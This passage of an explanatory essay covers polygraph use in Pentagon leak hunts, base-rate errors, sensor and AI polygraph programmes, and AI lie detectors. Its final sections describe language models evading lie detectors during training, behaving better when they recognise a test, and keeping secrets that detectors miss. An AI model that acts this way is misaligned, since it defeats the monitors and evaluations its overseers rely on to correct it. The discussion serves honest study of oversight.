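*The FBI and other agencies are using polygraphs to find leakers* (Michigan Public, April 2025) reported that the FBI, the Department of Homeland Security and the Department of Defense were using polygraphs to find people who give information to journalists. The Pentagon tested several senior officers that year, including the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. According to Salon (2025), the Pentagon stopped the tests after an adviser complained to the White House that he was being unfairly targeted.

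In August 2026, investigators gave polygraph tests to about 50 officers and civilians on the Joint Staff, which helps to plan military operations. *Pentagon Puts Roughly 50 Joint Staff Members Through Polygraph Tests* (Loving, 2026) cites a *New York Times* report that the investigators were looking for the source of leaks about the war with Iran, especially about the munitions shortage it caused. They asked whether the staff members had given such information to journalists.

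Polygraph tests are routine for people with access to the most sensitive secrets, but analysts and unnamed officials considered their use on this scale in a leak investigation rare, if not unprecedented, according to The New Indian Express' *Top US military officials face lie-detectors in hunt over leaked munitions data* (2026). The Pentagon's spokesman, Sean Parnell, would not comment on the investigation but said protecting classified information was critical to the safety of American troops.

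A leak investigation has an advantage over routine screening because investigators can test only people who had access to the information, which raises the base rate. If one of the 50 was the source, and the error rates from the Council's strict cutoff applied, the test would have an 80 percent chance of catching that person and would also flag about 8 innocent colleagues. If there were five sources, it would catch about 4 of them and flag about 7 innocent people. Both results are far better than 8 spies among 1,606 failures, but most of the people who failed would still be innocent.

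In October, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth dismissed Lieutenant General Brett Sylvia, the Joint Staff's head of strategy, plans and policy. According to an internal report described in *Fired general admitted to leaking classified Iran and Ukraine info, report says* (Caputo and Novelly, 2026), Sylvia admitted giving classified information to two reporters. An American official told Caputo and Novelly that Sylvia admitted this after failing four polygraph tests, though another Pentagon official had told the Associated Press that there were three. Sylvia did not immediately respond to Caputo and Novelly's request for comment, and the government was still investigating.

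If the report is accurate, this is an example of the polygraph's utility, because the tests came before an admission. It is much weaker evidence of validity, since we don't know how many other people failed and had nothing to admit. Studies based on confessions leave out those people too. Repeated failures add less evidence than they seem to, because a frightened innocent officer could also fail four times. The admission is stronger evidence than the failures, especially if investigators can confirm its details. According to the report, Sylvia described meeting a reporter at a diner and handed over a personal phone for examination.

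Officials nevertheless cited the general's failed polygraph tests to defend the dismissal in public. Gosztola (2026), in *Leak Outing Fired General As Alleged Leaker Likely Violated Privacy Law*, quotes Cody Harnish, a former army lawyer, who says that the Privacy Act of 1974 protects polygraph results and that disclosing them broke the law. CBS News' *Pentagon disclosure about fired general's failed polygraph may have violated privacy laws* (2026) reports similar concerns from other attorneys. Whether or not the disclosure was legal, announcing a failed test invites the public to treat it as proof of guilt rather than a reason to investigate.

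Brian O'Neill, who spent 27 years at the CIA, opposes the leak tests. In *The Pentagon is using polygraphs to hunt leakers*, O'Neill (2026) calls them "more theater than fact" and is wary of how certain they can seem. The Supreme Court similarly wrote in 1998 that there is no way to know whether a polygraph examiner's conclusion is accurate in a particular case.

These objections need not trouble someone like McCuin, who already considers the machine a prop and values it for the admissions it prompts. Such a defender has more reason to worry about Gosztola's argument that the tests discourage employees from reporting waste, fraud and abuse. An employee who fears a false accusation may avoid all conversations with journalists, including those that reveal no secrets, so the fear that deters illegal leaks can also deter legitimate disclosures.

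### New sensors and AI analysis

The Pentagon is also trying to modernise the polygraph through a programme called Polygraph+, run by its Defense Innovation Unit, which adapts commercial technology for military use. One reason for the programme is a backlog of security clearances, according to DefenseScoop's *Defense Department moving to automate polygraph processes*. By July 2024, the unit had chosen two companies to build prototypes, according to a public-records request by Feathers (2024), *DIU credibility assessment open solicitation submissions*.

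One of the companies, Presage, is using consumer cameras to measure bodily responses from a distance, and the other, Altec, specialises in sensors that monitor signals from the body. Potomac Officers Club's *DIU Developing Enhanced Credibility Assessment Tool* names four universities that will evaluate the prototypes, including the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The Pentagon expects the new tools to be easier to use and more accurate. Biometric Update describes further Pentagon-funded research into whether pupil size and eye movements reveal deception as reliably as a polygraph does.

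Better sensors could make the readings more reliable, and a camera might make the test less unpleasant, but neither would stop an innocent person from reacting to an accusation. Automation could also worsen the base-rate problem by making it cheap to test more people. If an agency with a strict cutoff extended its screening from 10,000 people to 100,000, and none of the additional people were spies, it would flag about 16,000 innocent people to catch the same 8 spies.

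The Pentagon has been less clear about its plans for AI. *Has the Pentagon given up on AI polygraph analysis of trustworthiness?* (Sternstein, 2026) reports that, as of July, the Pentagon had been preparing AI tools to estimate trustworthiness from text, voices and faces. Declassified slides and earlier Pentagon statements described the work. National security lawyers, scientists and AI auditors criticised it, and Defense News asked the Pentagon to respond.

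The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency, which vets people for security clearances, replied in a statement that Defense News published on October 5. The agency said research for its "Modernizing Polygraph" project did not include generative AI or large language models. It also ruled out voice analysis, the coding of facial movements as signs of emotion, and the analysis of *micro-expressions* (very brief facial movements). The agency will continue to monitor new scientific methods in case they become useful. It did not address other AI models that, according to the slides, researchers had been developing to find patterns of deception in speech and writing.

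Some computer analysis of polygraph charts is reasonable, because a program can use more of the information in a chart than an examiner does and applies the same rule to everyone. The National Research Council accepted in 2003 that this might improve accuracy, but it expected only a modest gain and had not seen one demonstrated. A program also needs labeled examples to learn from. If the labels come from confessions, the training data will leave out most of the polygraph's mistakes, so the program will have little chance to learn to avoid them.

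Critics told Defense News that AI analysis of speech and faces lacks scientific support and would compound errors. Excluding voices and faces avoids two particularly weak proxies for lying. But software that looks for deceptive wording would need the same kind of validation, because nervousness, fluency or speaking a second language can also affect how someone speaks.

### When the person or model can change the reading

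A spy may have prepared for the test, unlike most people in polygraph experiments. The National Research Council reports that people can deliberately alter every bodily response a polygraph records, and that some liars have passed laboratory tests by doing so. It is unknown whether they could fool an examiner trained to look for such efforts. There is also no evidence on whether innocent people could improve their chances of passing in the same way.

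If 5 of the 10 spies in the Council's example could reliably pass, the strict cutoff would catch 4 spies instead of 8 and would still flag 1,598 innocent employees. The 5 who could pass would probably be those with the most training and support, and therefore the most dangerous. Accuracy figures from untrained volunteers are therefore most misleading for the people an agency most wants to catch. A spy can beat a test that detects a correlate of lying by changing the correlate, without having to tell the truth.

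Training a language model against an imperfect test can lead to a form of Goodhart's law. For example, a developer might use a lie detector during training and penalise the model for every answer that the detector flags. The model could avoid the penalty by becoming honest or by lying in ways that the detector misses. *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors Can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (Cundy and Gleave, 2025) found that either can happen, depending partly on how accurate the detector is.

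After training a model against a lie detector, a developer can't tell from the detector alone whether the model lies less. Suppose a model lies in 30 of 100 answers and the detector flags 24 of those lies. After training, the detector flags only one. The model may have almost stopped lying, or it may lie as often as before without being caught. To find out, the developer needs evidence that wasn't used in training, such as answers whose truth someone can check.

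A model's behaviour can also change because it recognises a test. Developers test a model to predict how it will behave in use, so behaviour under test is a proxy. Suppose a model misbehaves in 10 percent of ordinary tasks but never when it recognises a test. If it recognises 80 percent of tests, it will misbehave in 2 percent of all tests. If its successor recognises 95 percent, that figure will fall to 0.5 percent. The successor will look four times safer even if it behaves no better in use.

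The best-behaved model in Kaplan's December 2026 comparison was also the most likely to recognise a test. Recognition may not have caused the better score, because a more capable model could both behave better and be better at recognising tests. Researchers could investigate by giving a model the same task in versions that vary in how much they look like a test. If the model behaves worse as the task looks more realistic, its ordinary test scores are too favourable.

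### Weak and strong hopes for AI lie detectors

Cooney, Africa and Irving, who tested lie detectors on models trained to keep secrets, describe a weak hope that a detector will provide one useful sign among many that a model may be deceiving someone. They distinguish this from the strong hope that it will support high-confidence claims about what a model believes.

A detector can satisfy the weak hope even if most of its alarms are false. Suppose that 100 of 100,000 conversations contain a lie, and that a detector catches half of the lies and wrongly flags 1 percent of the honest conversations. It will flag 50 lies and 999 honest conversations, so fewer than 1 in 20 of its alarms will be correct. But a reviewer who reads only the 1,049 flagged conversations can find half of the lies with about a hundredth of the work of reading every conversation. Each false alarm takes the reviewer only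 a few minutes to read, which is far less harmful than wrongly flagging an employee, whose career could end as a result.

The reviewer can do better by adding a second detector if it makes different mistakes. If the second has the same error rates and its errors are independent of the first's, about 25 of the lies and 10 of the honest conversations will trigger both detectors, so 71 percent of their joint alarms will be correct. However, if both detectors respond to role-play, they may flag the same conversations, and the second will then add no information.

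A developer might ask a model whether it has a hidden aim and use a lie detector to confirm that "no" is an honest answer. To rely on the result, the developer would need to know how often the detector misses this kind of lie, but might have no confirmed examples of such lies on which to measure it. Asking the question many times would not help if the detector made the same error each time.

The detectors that Cooney and colleagues tested without access to the model's reasoning fall well short of this. They did worst on models trained to keep a secret, whose lies are most like those a worried developer would be looking for. Such a detector might still help a reviewer decide what to read first, but a developer could not rely on it to show that a model was telling the truth about its aims.
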